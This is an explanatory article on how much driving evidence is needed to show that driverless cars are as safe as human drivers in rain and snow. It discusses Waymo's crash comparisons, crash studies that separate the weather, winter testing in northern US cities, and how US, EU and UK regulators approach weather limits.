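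A short record without serious crashes proves little, as Waymo's record in Atlanta shows. Its cars drove more than 5.4 million miles there without a crash that caused a serious or fatal injury, while human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 such crashes over the same distance. A fleet as safe as human drivers would still have about a 30% chance of having none.

### Getting evidence from fewer miles

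Less serious events are more common, so a company can measure them sooner. The injury rates below come from Waymo's human benchmark, which counts vehicles involved in crashes on city streets. The figures in the third column come from the rule of three.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one | Total if 1 mile in 200 is snowy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.012 | 250 million | 50 billion |
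| Crash with serious or fatal injury | 0.21 | 14 million | 2.9 billion |
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 160 million |

Testing safety in each condition becomes feasible for a large fleet when the company counts injury crashes instead of deaths, even allowing for a few injuries during the test. The company then has to assume that a system with fewer injuries will also have fewer deaths, which may not be true in every condition. A car that handles slow, icy junctions well but occasionally enters deep water could have very few injury crashes, with an unusually high share of them deadly.

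Near misses are even more common. Engineers often define them by time to collision, which is the gap to an obstacle divided by the closing speed. A car that approaches a stopped lorry at 10 m/s from 10 m away has a time to collision of one second. It can stop in about 6 m on a dry road with μ = 0.8, but it needs 51 m on ice with μ = 0.1 and will crash unless it can steer around the lorry. The company therefore can't use the ratio of near misses to crashes on dry roads to estimate how many crashes will happen on ice. It may also miss the worst cases, because a car that doesn't detect a flooded road won't brake hard for it.

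Another option is to borrow evidence from dry roads by giving each dry mile a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$n_\text{effective} = n_\text{snow} + w\, n_\text{dry}$$

With $w = 0$, the company still needs 50 billion miles in total without a death. With $w = 0.01$ it needs about 17 billion, and with $w = 0.1$ about 2.4 billion. Some borrowing is reasonable, because a car that stops for red lights on a dry road will probably recognise them in light snow. But driving on dry roads doesn't test whether the car brakes early enough on ice, and the result depends mostly on the value chosen for $w$. The company could at least check its choice by testing whether the rate of injury crashes in snow is close to the rate on dry roads.

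Simulation can also provide evidence. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a test that estimates a system's crash rate among simulated human drivers. Its developers adjust how often those drivers make each type of error until the simulated mix of crashes matches real statistics. They assume that the number of crashes an error causes rises in proportion to how often drivers make it. This holds only for small changes, so they adjust in repeated steps. A version for snow would need statistics on how people crash in snow and realistic models of tyres and sensors.

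### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |
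| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |

Waymo's crash data come from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and the human data come from police reports in the same counties. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. It also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city.

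The comparison has no separate results for rain or snow. The five areas get too little snow for this, and Waymo acknowledges that neither its own data nor the human data include it. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day either, but a separate Waymo study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues does. They combined crash records with hourly traffic data to work out how far people drive at each hour. According to Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, which reproduces much of a company post, the cars had lower crash rates than people in every time window. Over 127 million miles, they had 359 fewer injury crashes than expected, 189 of them between 8 pm and 4 am.

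The same approach could work for rain. Researchers could match the hourly traffic data with rain-gauge records to estimate how many miles people drive in wet conditions, and Waymo could do the same with its own logs.

### What a good average can hide

Suppose 5% of miles are wet and people crash equally often per mile on wet and dry roads. A system that crashed 90% less often than people on dry roads but twice as often on wet ones would still crash about 80% less often overall. A system could therefore have an average close to Waymo's 82% and still have a serious weakness in the rain, though nothing in the published data suggests that Waymo's does.

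Waymo also parks its cars during some storms, while the human benchmark includes people who drive through them. This favours Waymo slightly. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that only 4.9% of human crashes in a similar set of cities happened on wet surfaces. Even if Waymo had never driven on wet roads, a human benchmark that excluded them would be at most about 5% lower.

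On average, Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the places and conditions where the cars have driven. The result for serious injuries is also strong. In Los Angeles, for example, the cars had no serious-injury crashes in 67 million miles, while the benchmark implies about 10. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift (2026)* cites a separate comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 and concludes that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them.

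The average human driver is a fairly low standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A sober driver who slows down in snow would be harder to beat.

### Crash studies that separate the weather

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, read the reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes involving driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% below that of human drivers, a larger difference partly because about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty.

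They also split the crashes by surface and light.

| Share of crashes | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| On a wet surface | 3.1% (2 of 64) | 4.9% |
| In the dark | 40.6% | 26.7% |

Teoh and colleagues point out that these shares are not crash rates, because nobody has published how many miles the cars drove in each condition. If Waymo's cars drove 5% of their miles on wet roads, their two crashes there would give a rate of 0.8 per million miles, far below the human average of 4.06 for all conditions. If they drove only 1% on wet roads, the rate would be 4, about the same as the human average. Neither figure would be precise, because each is based on only two crashes.

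A 2024 study by Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding in *Nature Communications* compared about 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to more than 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The Driven's *Self-driving cars are safer, just not at dawn or dusk* reports that the automated vehicles were more likely to crash in challenging weather and when turning. The study is sometimes cited as evidence that self-driving cars do badly in poor weather, but it can't settle how safe a robotaxi is on a wet road. It covered only vehicles that had crashed, didn't measure how far any of them drove in the rain, and mixed driverless cars with cars that had a supervising driver.

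Researchers who lack mileage figures for each road condition can partly make up for this with quasi-induced exposure, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses to compare crash types. The method treats cars that other drivers hit as a rough sample of the traffic. If 5% of the Waymos that other drivers hit were on wet roads, perhaps 5% of Waymo's driving was on wet roads too. This estimate would be somewhat high if other drivers are more likely to hit a car when the road is wet.

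### Winter tests in 2025 and 2026

Waymo spent the winter of 2025–26 testing in northern cities with specialists at the wheel. In Philadelphia, it began with manual driving in the summer and switched to autonomous driving with a specialist on board in December, according to Hunt (2026). The company's footage from the city shows a freshly ploughed street with a light dusting of snow, but its cars drove in tougher conditions in New York, Denver and Detroit. Waymo also worked on problems that braking tests don't cover, such as how to charge electric cars efficiently in the cold and where to drop passengers when a snowbank blocks the kerb.

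Denver had a warm, dry winter that season. In *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, Waymo told Fish that what one car learns benefits the whole fleet, and that the company had data from snowier cities. Relying on data from other cities is sensible for recognising snow, but Denver's slopes and ploughing routines may differ from those in Minneapolis.

Waymo began offering public rides without a driver in Denver in September 2026, across 60 square miles. CBS News' *Waymo begins offering rides in Denver* describes the city as an important testing ground because of its winters. In KUNC's *Waymo has arrived in Denver* (2026), Scott Moura of the University of California, Berkeley, answered "we'll see" when asked whether the cars would be safer than human drivers there in bad weather and around road works.

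Waymo has begun driving without a specialist in Detroit, but only its employees can ride at first, according to *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities*. An analyst quoted in the article expects a limited service by the end of the year and a full public opening in early 2027. Tesla has also brought its camera-only robotaxis to the city, according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026), so both companies may soon have results from the same storms.

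Fairbanks, Alaska, is the harshest site so far. Alaska's governor announced in November 2026 that Waymo would test two vehicle models there in heavy snow. RedState, a conservative news site, reports that specialists will be at the wheel and that a local transport planner listed ice fog, snowbanks and markings hidden under ice among the challenges.

Denver therefore comes closest to having a public driverless service in snow, although the Los Angeles Times reported in late November that Waymo had not finished its snow testing. None of these reports describes a driverless car carrying paying passengers through snow.

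One winter in Denver probably won't be enough to show whether Waymo's cars are as safe as human drivers in snow. Waymo drove about 3.2 million miles in Atlanta between April and June 2026. If it drove as far in Denver in a winter and 10% of those miles were snowy, it would collect 320,000 snowy miles. By the rule of three, it would need about 800,000 snowy miles, or two and a half such winters, without an injury crash to show that it matched the human benchmark. It could reach that total sooner by combining miles from different cities, if snow in Denver is similar enough to snow in Detroit.

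### What regulators ask for

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. These cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but no federal test checks whether an automated driving system can cope with rain or ice. NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls after the cars are on the road.

States can add their own requirements. Under California's 2018 deployment rules, manufacturers had to name the conditions in which their cars could not operate reliably, such as snow, fog, black ice and wet roads, and certify that the cars would not drive themselves outside their operational design domain. A company could meet these rules without testing in snow by listing it as a condition its cars could not handle.

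The European Union requires fully automated vehicles to be approved before launch. Under Regulation 2022/1426, the manufacturer describes the conditions the system is designed for (its operational design domain), including weather limits. It also presents evidence that the system is safe in those conditions and can recognise when it is about to leave them. Authorities review that evidence and carry out their own tests. The draft United Nations rules take a similar approach.

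The EU regulation also includes an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles. A company would need to drive 750 million miles without a death to demonstrate from driving alone that its system meets the target. The target applies to the system as a whole, so a good record in dry weather could outweigh a poor one in snow.

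Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver. An authorisation can be limited to particular places and circumstances. The standard suits bad weather well, because a careful driver slows down on ice and sometimes stays at home. It is harder to measure than an average driver's safety, because crash statistics don't separate careful drivers from the rest. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

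None of these rules sets a minimum number of miles, or a maximum crash rate, for each type of weather. American companies don't have to publish their total mileage, though Waymo does so voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require companies to report mileage by month and place, and to list driverless and supervised miles separately. January figures for Denver would roughly show how much winter driving the cars had done, but researchers would need the number of miles driven on snow and ice to calculate a crash rate for those conditions.
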